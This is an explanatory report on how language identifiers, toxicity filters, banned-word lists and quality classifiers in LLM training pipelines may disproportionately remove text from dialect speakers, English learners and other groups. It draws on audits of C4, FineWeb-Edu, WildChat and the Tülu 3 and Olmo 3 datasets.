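# Whose requests are filtered out as low quality in alignment data

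## How a request becomes training data, and where it can be dropped

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude learns in two phases. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict very large amounts of text, mostly from the web. This teaches it language but doesn't reliably make it answer questions. It learns to do that in the second phase, from a much smaller set of alignment data, which consists of requests, answers, and judgments about which answers are better. Many of the requests come from real people who typed them into a chat window for their own purposes. Developers discard requests that look broken, repetitive, offensive, unclear or too easy, and add many written by other models.

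Some people are still learning English, some speak a dialect with its own grammar, and some find writing hard in any language. A test for good requests that favors one way of writing will favor the people who write that way. The finished model may then work better for them than for everyone else, depending on what happens to a request between the chat window and the training run.

A tenant in Manchester whose first language is Turkish might type, "landlord not give back my deposit 3 month already, how i can write letter for him". Most human readers would understand this at once.

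### The stages after pretraining

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for turning requests into training data. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 and hired 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and the team trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of 33,000 requests, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score meant to predict human preference. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chat model answered 31,000 requests and the team adjusted it toward answers that scored well. The contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The choice of requests matters because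 a fairly small number of them can change a model this much.

*WildTrace* (2026) explains that in the first of these steps, the model usually learns only from the answer, with the request serving as context. The tenant's sentence would therefore give the model practice in reading and answering such requests well, rather than teach it to write like the tenant. A filter that drops the sentence removes that practice.

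Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of the separate reward model. DPO trains the chat model directly on triples of a request, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a current version of the sequence: supervised examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the DPO stage of its reasoning models, the team took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much weaker model, rather than asking people to compare answers. Elsewhere, developers use a general language model, called an LLM judge, to compare answers. This is cheap, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the data may inherit the judge's biases. Commercial developers also repeat the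 cycle with fresh requests and new reward models, so a request like the tenant's can be screened more than once.

### Where the request can drop out

Most possible requests are never written because most people don't use AI. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center and found that about half never use a chatbot, rising to roughly three-quarters among those 65 and older. Much of this is by choice, as six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third gave not knowing how to use one.

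Language plays a larger part elsewhere. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) compared 147 countries and economies. Where languages with little digital text dominate, it found that the share of people using AI is about 20% lower than income, electricity, internet access and age structure would predict. Other speakers of these languages use AI in English. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from 2024 and found that English was strongly over-represented in Asian and African countries. Languages that models handled badly were especially scarce. Much of the English in chat logs is therefore probably somebody's second language, so the tenant's case is not unusual.

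After typing the request, the tenant could still refuse to let it be used for training. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six large American developers and concluded that all six train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some do not. The policies are long and legalistic, and make no allowance for differences in education or native language. Opting out may well have the opposite effect from the other points where requests are dropped, because the people most likely to find and understand the setting are confident readers of English. It would tend to remove their requests and leave the tenant's in.

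The automatic steps come next. Developers often use language identification software, which labels a text's language, to keep only what looks like English. The software usually works from short runs of letters. The tenant's request, at sixteen words, would probably pass, but "deposit letter pls" would be at more risk. These tools still fail on short inputs, according to *Are you speaking my languages?* (2026), which gives the example of "ja", a word in more than ten languages. Developers also choose the minimum probability at which a text counts as English. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) records cut-offs for English web pages from 0.5 to 0.99, and notes that a lower cut-off can reduce the software's bias against minority dialects.

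Deduplication removes repeated requests. Ouyang and colleagues dropped requests that shared a long opening with another and took at most 200 from any one user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) starts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and discards any conversation whose first message contains a seven-word sequence that occurs more than 100 times in the collection. If anything, unusual wording protects a request at this step, and the tenant's sentence is unlikely to have a duplicate.

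Safety filters remove text that a detector flags as toxic, and the widely used version of WildChat has already been through two such detectors. The tenant's request should pass unless it contains a swear word. A request written in African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, is less certain to pass. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) cites two studies in which toxicity detectors scored tweets with AAL features as more offensive than tweets without them. Albalak and colleagues also mention that lists of banned words catch legal and medical text that merely uses those words.

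The tenant's request is at serious risk from quality filters, the rules, classifiers or models that decide which requests stay. Developers have many to choose from; *Data Caricatures* (2025) audits sixteen for web text alone. For requests, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a recipe that treats unclear, ambiguous or conflicting ones as low quality and detects them indirectly, through the scores that a reward model gives to the answers. A large gap between two answers' scores counts as a sign that the request allows several readings. "Write letter for him" could mean a letter *to* the landlord or a letter on the landlord's *behalf*, so if one sampled answer takes the wrong reading, the scores diverge and the filter drops the request. The same recipe keeps only users with at least three conversations, so it would exclude a tenant who came once, for one letter, however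 clear the request was.

Requests can also be dropped for being too easy or too hard. During reinforcement learning, the Olmo 3 team had the model answer each request several times and removed any request on which the answers all earned the same reward, whether all were right or all were wrong, because the model can't learn from identical rewards.

Finally, a request written by a model, called a synthetic request, can replace one from a user. The supervised data for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model contain about 2.25 million examples. Of these, 76,209 are requests from WildChat, while 220,530 come from a single set that a model wrote to fit invented personas. The developer then needs fewer requests from users, so some are left out without anyone having rejected them.

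### Whose writing differs, and in what way

It is tempting to lump these writers together as people with "non-standard" English, but a filter meets something different in each case.

Dialects of English have their own grammar, so a filter that marks dialect features down as errors is wrong about the language. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) draws on a linguists' atlas that records 235 grammatical features across 77 varieties of English. "There's 66 fish", with a singular verb before a plural, is regular usage in many of them. AAL can leave out "is", as in "he woke", and uses "finna" for something about to happen. Singaporean English has structures that differ systematically from the American standard, and *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) links them to its long contact with other languages.

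Learners' errors follow patterns. Lee and colleagues model learner English as a product of the learner's proficiency and first language. The tenant's missing "does" and "the" are typical learner errors. Researchers who try to guess a writer's native language, as in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (2025), look for clues in spelling, sentence structure, word choice and idiom. Some of these errors leave the meaning intact, but others, such as "for him", blur it. This makes it hard to call a filter simply biased when it drops learners' requests.

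Informal writers can usually produce standard prose but see no need to for a chatbot, so they abbreviate and skip punctuation. People with low literacy may write much shorter requests than others do, or speak instead, in which case a speech recognizer adds errors before the text reaches any filter. People with unusual needs may write well but still have their requests removed. For example, a patient who asks in perfect English about a rare bowel disease could use a word on a banned list or raise a topic that the developer has decided to reduce in the data. The Olmo 3 team reduced the number of WildChat requests on topics it considered irrelevant to its model, including image requests and excessive greetings.

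### Retention rates, and why strictness matters

The basic measure is the retention rate, the share of a group's requests that survives a filter:

retention rate = requests from the group that the filter keeps ÷ requests from the group that enter the filter

Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, tested four language identifiers on tweets rather than requests. Using census data on where people tweeted from and a statistical model of their vocabulary, they selected 10,000 tweets whose language aligned with African American neighborhoods and 10,000 whose language aligned with white neighborhoods, then grouped them by length. Nearly all the tweets were English. Among those of five words or fewer, Twitter's own identifier labeled 54.0% of the African American-aligned tweets as English, compared with 73.7% of the white-aligned ones. Keeping only the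 tweets labeled English would have made short African American-aligned tweets appear 27% rarer, relative to white-aligned ones, than they really were. Above fifteen words, the same tool labeled more of the African American-aligned tweets as English (98.5%, compared with 95.1%). The tools are old now, but the lesson about length holds, and 41.7% of the African American-aligned tweets in the full collection had five words or fewer. A lenient confidence cut-off does not always help, since another of the tools classified "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence.

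Strictness matters much more when requests are filtered by quality score. Suppose two groups' scores each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the second group's average is 0.3 lower. This difference is small, since a random request from the second group would still score higher than a random one from the first about 42% of the time. A developer then keeps every request that scores above a cutoff.

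| First group kept | Second group kept | Gap in percentage points | Second group's rate ÷ first group's | Second group's share of what is left, from an even start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 6 | 0.93 | 48% |
| 23% | 15% | 8 | 0.65 | 39% |
| 2.5% | 1.2% | 1.3 | 0.48 | 32% |

Each group's scores are the same in every row. Only the cutoff changes, and as it gets stricter, the second group's share of the data falls from nearly half to under a third. The middle row is realistic, since one published filter kept 4,538 of 20,000 real requests. The gap in percentage points is smallest in the last row, where the second group fares worst, so reporting only that gap makes the harshest filter look the fairest. The ratio is a better measure when a filter keeps few requests.

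Real scores need not follow this curve. If the second group's scores were more spread out, a very strict cutoff could even favor that group. Requests also pass through several filters in a row, so small differences multiply. If each of four filters keeps the second group's requests at 95% of the first group's rate, the second group's overall retention rate is about 81% of the first group's. Retention rates also count only requests that somebody typed, so they leave out people who never opened the chat window.

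### Three claims to keep apart

Writing on this subject often makes three claims together. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer who uses language identification to keep only English. It concludes that the system would remove all non-standard English and that the resulting model would perform poorly for people who write it. "All" is too strong, given Blodgett and O'Connor's numbers, and the rest of the argument needs to be examined one claim at a time.

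- **Unequal filtering:** a filter removes a larger share of some groups' requests. Retention rates, group by group, can settle this.
- **Unequal service:** finished models give some groups worse answers. The test is to put the same question in different kinds of English and compare what comes back.
- **A causal link:** the filtering produces the worse service. Neither of the other two kinds of evidence can establish this, even when both are solid.

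Filtering out a group's requests may not make a model serve that group worse, because models generalize. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages although such requests were very rare in its alignment data, so a model may well cope with a request that omits "the". Poor service also has other possible causes, such as thin coverage of a dialect in pretraining or contractors who misread it. It may even be why the requests are missing. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* hypothesizes that people stay away because models serve their languages badly, and people who stay away leave no requests to filter.

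Testing the causal claim requires training two models on equal amounts of data, with only the filter differing, and comparing how well each serves the groups in question. There is a rough precedent in models that learn from images and captions. *FineVision* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which restricting web data to English captions harmed performance for under-represented socioeconomic groups. The same restriction raised scores on Western-centric benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have concluded that the filter improved the model.

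## Audits of web-text filters: school newspapers, personal websites and a list of banned words

The best evidence about whose writing gets filtered out comes from pretraining data, not alignment data. An auditor can learn something about who wrote a web page from its address and, often, from the school, town or business behind it. The raw text is also public. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit's regularly updated copy of the web, and anyone can run a published filter over it. Requests typed into a chat window aren't public and don't carry this information about their authors.

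Training uses web pages differently from requests, though. A model learns to reproduce the pages, so removing a group's pages gives it less practice in writing like that group as well as in reading what the group writes.

### A filter built from Wikipedia, books and popular links

To filter 45 terabytes of Common Crawl for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell text it trusted from a random sample of the web, then sampled pages according to their scores. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description as a logistic regression, which adds up weights for each word or short run of words and converts the total into a probability. The trusted side held 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. The other side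 held 240 million words of ordinary web text. The classifier told the two apart with about 92% accuracy. Its "high quality" score is the probability that a text came from the trusted side.

In the trusted Reddit-linked collection, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* at the top.

To find out whose writing resembles this, the team collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit the purpose because they offer roughly the same genre of writing from many different neighborhoods. The team then matched 968 of the schools to census and education records and ran a regression on each school's average score to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed.

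A school in a wholly rural county scored 6.9 percentage points lower than one in a wholly urban county. Every 17-point rise in the share of local adults with a degree added one point, as did every doubling of local home values. Larger schools and public schools also scored slightly higher. None of these effects is large alone, but they tend to occur together. For example, the regression predicts a gap of about 14 points between two schools that differ in several of these ways. The higher-scoring school has 2,400 students and is in a wholly urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. The lower-scoring school has 300 students and is in a wholly rural county, where 15% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000.

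Even so, all the factors together accounted for 14% of the variation between schools (R² = 0.14). Much of the rest probably comes from what the students chose to write about. In a separate regression on 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

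The study shows that the filter's scores rise modestly with wealth, schooling and urbanization. It reports average scores, not the share of articles the filter would keep or remove. It also describes neighborhoods rather than authors, and teachers may have edited some of the articles. Most importantly, it did not measure dialect. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) cites it as having found that filters disproportionately discard text in non-standard varieties, a claim that may be true but that the study did not test.

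### What the score rewards

Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether the filter's scores match other judgments of quality. They scored about 17,600 news articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable or unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning nonfiction and novels, and lower than fan fiction.

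The check most relevant to learners used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Examiners' marks correlated with the filter's scores at only 0.12, so either one explains less than 2% of the variation in the other. The essay question mattered far more. By the regression's estimates, the filter would score a middling essay on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are at about 74%, and one on any of the other seven questions at 21% or less. One of those seven asked whether it is best to travel in a group, which led test-takers to write about personal experiences.

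This result is only partly reassuring for the tenant in Manchester. A learner's errors seem to have little effect on this kind of filter. If it had been reacting mainly to missing articles and wrong verb forms, weak essays should have scored far below strong ones, and they didn't. But most of the essays scored low, whatever their mark. The study had no essays by native speakers on the same questions, so it can't separate the effect of learner English from the effect of writing an exam essay.

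Gururangan and colleagues explain their findings using *language ideology*, a sociolinguistic term for the often unspoken beliefs that people use to justify how a society treats different ways of speaking and writing. For example, a teacher who calls "he late" unclear, when everyone in the room has understood it, is presenting a belief about a dialect as a fact about clarity. Gururangan and colleagues argue that the filter reflects a belief of this sort. OpenAI could introduce it just by treating Wikipedia, books and popular news as the standard, without ever deciding that rural students write badly. The researchers add that any choice of training text involves some such belief, so no corpus is truly general-purpose.

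The idea fits OpenAI's choice of trusted text well. It fits the scores less well, because so much of their variation comes from subject matter. A filter that scores writing about food and holidays lower than writing about elections affects whose writing is included, but that effect may have little to do with the writers' grammar.

### Ten filters on 10.3 million websites

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the owners say who they are. About 2.6 million of the sites belonged to individuals and the rest to organizations. The team used software to extract the owners' interests, occupations and locations from the "about" pages. The software assigned a country to 6.5 million sites and was right 91% of the time in a manual check. The team then tested filters on another page taken at random from each site.

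The ten filters were the rebuilt GPT-3 classifier, three versions of it that used different trusted text, a measure of how predictable a page is to a model trained on Wikipedia, a set of hand-written rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, and four language identifiers. To compare the scoring filters fairly, the team tried two cutoffs on each, a lenient one that removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and a strict one that kept only the highest-scoring 10%. Because of tied scores, two of the language identifiers removed 5.2% and 8.7% at the lenient cutoff instead of 10%. An occupation that loses much more than 10% of its pages at the lenient cutoff is therefore filtered out more often than pages overall.

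| Trusted text | Removed most often at the lenient cutoff | Kept most often at the strict cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% |
| Reddit links alone | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% |
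| Wikipedia alone | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% |

The classifiers differ only in their trusted text, which accounts for the differences between the rows. Reddit users link to pages about software and games, and Wikipedia has a lot on classical music. Home inspectors' pages score poorly in every row. Pages from people in more prestigious occupations scored higher on all five of the model-based quality filters, though the correlations were weak (0.17 to 0.23) and the prestige ratings were American. Pay mattered on only two of the ten filters.

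Individuals' pages did better than organizations' pages on almost every filter. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organizations' pages. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organizations have editors and money. Organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, with more product codes and fewer ordinary function words.

Topic mattered more than either. The Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from law firms' sites. Lucy and colleagues attribute this partly to pages that rely on pictures and have little text to score. Such pages may be useless for training a language model, so a high removal rate is not always a mistake.

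### English that software takes for another language

Removal rates under the Gopher rules differed only slightly by region. The rules removed 31% of pages linked to Eastern Asia, 30% of those linked to Southern Asia and 26% of those linked to North America or Northern Europe. The gaps were much wider with language identification. CLD2, one of the four tools, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe.

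Part of this gap reflects subject matter, because 29% of East Asian sites were in one low-scoring category, manufacturing and equipment. But the gap remains when topic and length are the same. In the paper's regressions, a page from Asia scored between 0.10 and 0.22 standard deviations below a comparable American page on all four language identifiers, but 0.06 standard deviations above it on the rebuilt GPT-3 quality classifier. So language identification, a step most developers regard as routine, held back English pages from Asia, rather than the quality classifier.

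Lucy and colleagues examined the paragraphs that the tools had labeled as non-English and found two causes. Some were in English but full of product names, personal names or places from outside the English-speaking world. Others were in another language, because the page mixed languages or repeated the same text in two languages. If a shop in Taipei writes its page in Chinese and good English, a tool that gives the whole page one label may discard the English too. The loss is probably larger than the study shows, because the team had already dropped pages that another setting of one of these tools scored below 0.5 for English.

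Errors can be far worse with speech. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) tested a large speech-based language identifier on three collections of English spoken by non-native speakers. It labeled 93% of the clips in one collection as English, 57% in another and only 14% in the third, which had the strongest accents by the paper's measure. When it was wrong, it usually chose the speaker's first language or a related one, such as Catalan for Spanish-accented English. A developer who used a tool like this to sort spoken requests by language could lose most of the requests from some speakers.

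### A list of banned words

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of 365 million English web pages that Google made from an April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. One of its filters removed every page containing any word from a public list of obscene terms. The list's original purpose was to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without this filter and compared the two versions. They sorted pages by dialect with the kind of vocabulary-based model that Blodgett and O'Connor used on tweets.

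| Pages whose vocabulary is | Removed | Retention rate | Relative to white-aligned pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American-aligned | 42% | 58% | 0.62 |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 68% | 0.72 |
| Other | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0.99 |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 93.8% | 1 |

These are actual retention rates, and the gaps are far larger than any in the school newspaper study. Much of what the list removed was also harmless. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% were sexual material, and the rest included pages on medicine, science, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. Among 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the team judged 22% and 36% respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual.

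The dialect figures are less reliable, however, because the model learned from tweets and does poorly on web pages. For *Data Caricatures*, three native speakers of AAL, all trained in linguistics, read over a thousand C4 texts that the model had labeled African American-aligned. They found features of AAL in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability of 50 to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave a probability over 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The readers thought that 51% of the texts in the filtered C4 that did contain AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements.

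The banned list also includes a word that many Black Americans use among themselves without offense, and a model that identifies AAL by vocabulary will tend to count that word as evidence of AAL. Some pages would then be labeled AAL and removed because of the same word.

Even so, the list does remove African American Language (AAL) disproportionately. *Data Caricatures* counted African American-aligned pages in the same two versions of C4, and its counts imply that the list removed 37% of them, close to the original 42%. It also used a separate tool that detects grammatical constructions rather than vocabulary, and every AAL construction it looked for became rarer after filtering. The missing "is" in sentences like "he running" had been the most common of these constructions, and its decline was among the largest. The 42% is a fair estimate for pages with a certain vocabulary, but nobody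 knows the rate for pages that AAL speakers wrote.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still counts banned-word lists among the popular ways to filter web text.

### Filters after GPT-3

Developers now select pages less by their resemblance to Wikipedia and more by grades from another model. The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, from the company Hugging Face. It was drawn from FineWeb, which had already been filtered with a language identifier, the Gopher rules and most of C4's rules. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the developers had Meta's Llama 3 grade sample pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades. Keeping pages with a grade of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or under 9%, while a cutoff of 2 left 5.4 trillion. At the stricter cutoff, even a small gap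 in average scores between two groups of pages can greatly change how much of each group is kept.

Another approach trains the classifier to favor text that resembles instructions and answers. The DataComp-LM project, for example, used a set of instructions with answers and a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit as its examples of good text. Such a filter selects web pages that resemble the data developers already use for alignment, so any narrowness in that data can spread back into pretraining. Developers also apply these filters in sequence. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, lists among its data sources a collection made by running the FineWeb-Edu classifier on the output of the DataComp-LM filter.

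The same standard is spreading to other languages. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic version that used FineWeb-Edu's grading instructions both in the original and in translation. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends the classifier to up to 100 languages besides English. Training the classifier on these languages raised the resulting models' average benchmark score only slightly, from 0.408 to 0.414 at best.

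*Data Caricatures* is the main audit of how the newer filters treat different dialects. It tested sixteen filters, including both of these designs, on web pages that the tweet-based model labeled with at least 80% confidence. Thirteen gave lower average scores to the African American-aligned pages than to the white-aligned ones. The audit also found that African American-aligned pages made up about 0.03% of FineWeb but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, so they were kept at roughly a thirtieth of the overall rate.

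That number is limited evidence about AAL speakers. If most of the pages carrying the label are song lyrics and keyword lists, a filter for educational text ought to drop them. The African American-aligned pages in the sixteen-filter test were also shorter on average (510 words versus 785), and several of these filters tend to mark down short texts. The audit's most reliable sample of AAL came from interview transcripts, which eleven of the sixteen filters scored higher than both lyrics and tweets. The audit included no transcripts of mainstream American English, so it did not test how the filters treat everyday AAL compared with everyday mainstream speech.

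Even less research looks at where the authors live. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to use web addresses to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual successor. They could label only about a quarter, and they warn that a label does not identify where the author lives. No one appears to have repeated the school newspaper study or *AboutMe* on an educational-value classifier, although such classifiers now affect far more training text than the GPT-3 filter did.

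In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted how often the words in 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour", appeared in training data. American spellings made up 75% of the relevant words in C4 and 77% in RefinedWeb, another large web corpus. The two collections used different filters, so the gap probably has little to do with filtering and arises because Americans publish more. Unusually, the study also covered alignment data. American forms accounted for 76% of the matches across 21 public datasets, and 81% in those for preferences, reward models and safety. Those datasets contain answers as well as requests, and models wrote many of the answers, so the figures can't show that British or Indian users' requests went missing.

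### Whether filtering makes models better anyway

A developer could accept all of this and still defend the filters by arguing that they make better models and that better models benefit everyone, including people whose pages are removed. The first claim has good support. FineWeb-Edu's developers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on up to 350 billion tokens, and *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports that it beat models trained on unfiltered text on three tests of school and general knowledge. The Arabic version of the filter produced the most accurate model of those compared, although it kept 137 billion words and a rival filter kept 171 billion.

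But the gain depends on the test. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on equal amounts of FineWeb-Edu and of DCLM, the dataset from the DataComp-LM project. The FineWeb-Edu model scored higher on those three tests. The model trained on DCLM, which has more conversational text, scored higher on two tests of everyday common sense. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM came close to the better of the two on most of the tests.

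Filters can also do worse than random selection. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared two methods of selecting text with a random selection from the same source. Both methods beat random selection on the tests they were aimed at, though one did so only narrowly. On other tests, using text from DCLM, one method scored 46.8 and the other 41.8, against 45.8 for random selection. Strict filtering can also hurt. Gururangan and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which aggressive use of a GPT-3-style filter made models worse at later tasks. *FineVision* examined data closer to requests, a collection of questions and answers about images, and found that keeping a broad range of examples gave better results than filtering hard by quality.

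None of these studies directly tests the second half of the defense, that everyone shares the gain. Their benchmarks consist mostly of exam questions and short passages in standard English. A model with more knowledge of tenancy law may well give the Manchester tenant a better answer, even if its training data included few pages by learners. It may also misinterpret such questions more often. Scores on standard English can't distinguish these two effects. The critics have not settled the matter either. Dodge and colleagues write that models will perform poorly on text from and about minorities as a direct consequence of the banned-word list, but they did not test this by training models with and without the list.

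### From pages to requests

Some of these filters would be absurd if a developer applied them to requests unchanged. The Gopher rules require at least 50 words, and the tenant's message has 16. They also require at least two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with", and the tenant used none. The word rule is meant to catch text that isn't real prose, but learners and people in a hurry often leave these words out. A developer who dropped the length rule but kept the word rule would still filter out the tenant's request.

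The GPT-3 filter would also work badly on requests. It gives lower scores to texts that are short or use "I" or "you", and most of what people type to a chatbot fits that description. A classifier trained on good requests instead of good web pages would avoid that problem, but it would still favor requests that resemble the examples its makers chose, as the case of the home inspectors shows.

Language identification and banned-word lists carry over most directly to requests, because developers can run the same tools on them unchanged. Language identifiers probably do more harm to requests than to web pages, since Blodgett and O'Connor found the widest gap on the shortest texts. Banned-word lists may do less harm overall, because a short request is less likely than a long page to contain a listed word, although patients may need to use those words.

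The rates found in these audits do not carry over to requests. A 42% loss among web pages full of rap lyrics cannot be used to predict the loss among requests from Black Americans, and the gap between rural and urban writers may be smaller or larger in requests for help with a letter than in school newspapers. To measure the rates for requests, an auditor would need the messages that entered the filter, the messages that passed it, and some knowledge of who wrote them.

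## What developers disclose about the requests they train on

As of November 2024, none of the 50 top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, had been released with its alignment data. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *Tülu 3*, when they released their own data. Without such data, nobody outside a company can work out whose requests its filters removed.

The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, having published the alignment data for two families of models, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Tülu 3 is a recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 models into chat models. Olmo 3, released a year later, reuses many of the same requests for models that the institute trained from scratch. Both get their real users' requests mainly from WildChat, so whose writing the models are trained on depends largely on who used WildChat.

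### Who used WildChat

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the log in *WildChat* by offering two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models and data. One chatbot ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other ran GPT-4. Users needed no account, but they had to agree to have their chats collected and then confirm in a second window that the chats could be published. The chatbots collected 1,039,785 public conversations from 204,736 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024.

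About 22% of the addresses were in the United States, 16% in Russia, 10% in China, 5% in Hong Kong and 4% in the United Kingdom. The paper lists nine places, none of them in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. English accounts for 53% of the turns (a turn is one message and its reply), Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%. Only 27% of the addresses were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, so second-language writers probably wrote a good deal of this English too. Other English-speaking countries and a few heavy users could explain part of the difference between the 53% and the 27%. Addresses also don't show a writer's dialect or fluency. A speaker of African American Language (AAL) in Chicago and a student newly arrived there from Seoul would both be counted under the United States.

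Zhao and colleagues warn that their users are not typical. Most of them probably had some connection to IT, because few others browse Hugging Face, and links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums. Anonymity may also have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that requires registration. At least one of two toxicity detectors flagged 10.5% of users' messages, mostly for sexual content, but both flagged only 3.7%. In a sample of English conversations, 62% opened with a request for help with writing, much of it creative.

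A single person can also supply a surprising number of the requests in a log. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes removing every conversation that mentions any of four characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club* to exclude one prolific user. The Olmo 3 team found the same characters in its data. One of them, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in an intermediate set of 57,819 examples, so the team limited every character to ten appearances. OpenAI addressed this kind of problem more directly for InstructGPT by limiting each user to 200 requests, regardless of topic.

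WildChat contains writing like the Manchester tenant's. Zhao and colleagues give "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975" as an example of an ambiguous request. The grammar is nonstandard, but the message is hard to interpret mainly because it contains no question. A filter for unclear requests could reasonably remove it, and a filter for bad grammar would also remove it, but for the wrong reason. WildChat also has many messages that mix languages, such as a question in Chinese about how to write the "introduction" of a paper, with only that word in English.

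### How Tülu 3 got from 23 million requests to 939,344

Lambert and colleagues began with 23,327,961 requests and used 939,344 of them, or 4%, for supervised training. Almost all of the unused requests came from one collection of nearly 22 million math problems, of which the team used 50,000. The team used 66% of the requests outside that collection.

The team looked for requests that were "diverse and high quality" and had a clear legal origin. It applied these criteria mostly to whole datasets, which it reviewed by hand. For example, it rejected ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, because those users had not agreed to have their conversations used for training.

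WildChat passed this review, but about nine in ten of its conversations still did not reach the supervised data:

- The team kept only conversations in which GPT-4 had answered, because it wanted answers from the best available model. GPT-4 had handled about 24% of the log.
- It removed 5.4% of these because they overlapped with its safety tests. Developers do this so that a model can't score well on a test by having seen the questions.
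- It removed empty messages and those containing certain keywords, such as "OpenAI".
- From the 241,307 requests in its count of the GPT-4 conversations, it took 100,000, to stop large datasets from crowding out small ones.

None of these steps filters by spelling or grammar. The largest one, the restriction to GPT-4, removed about three-quarters of the conversations based on which model had replied. This could still favor some groups if people who chose the GPT-4 chatbot wrote differently from those who chose the other one. The country and language figures in the WildChat paper combine the two chatbots, so they don't show whether this happened. The last step would leave each group's share about the same if the team drew the 100,000 at random.

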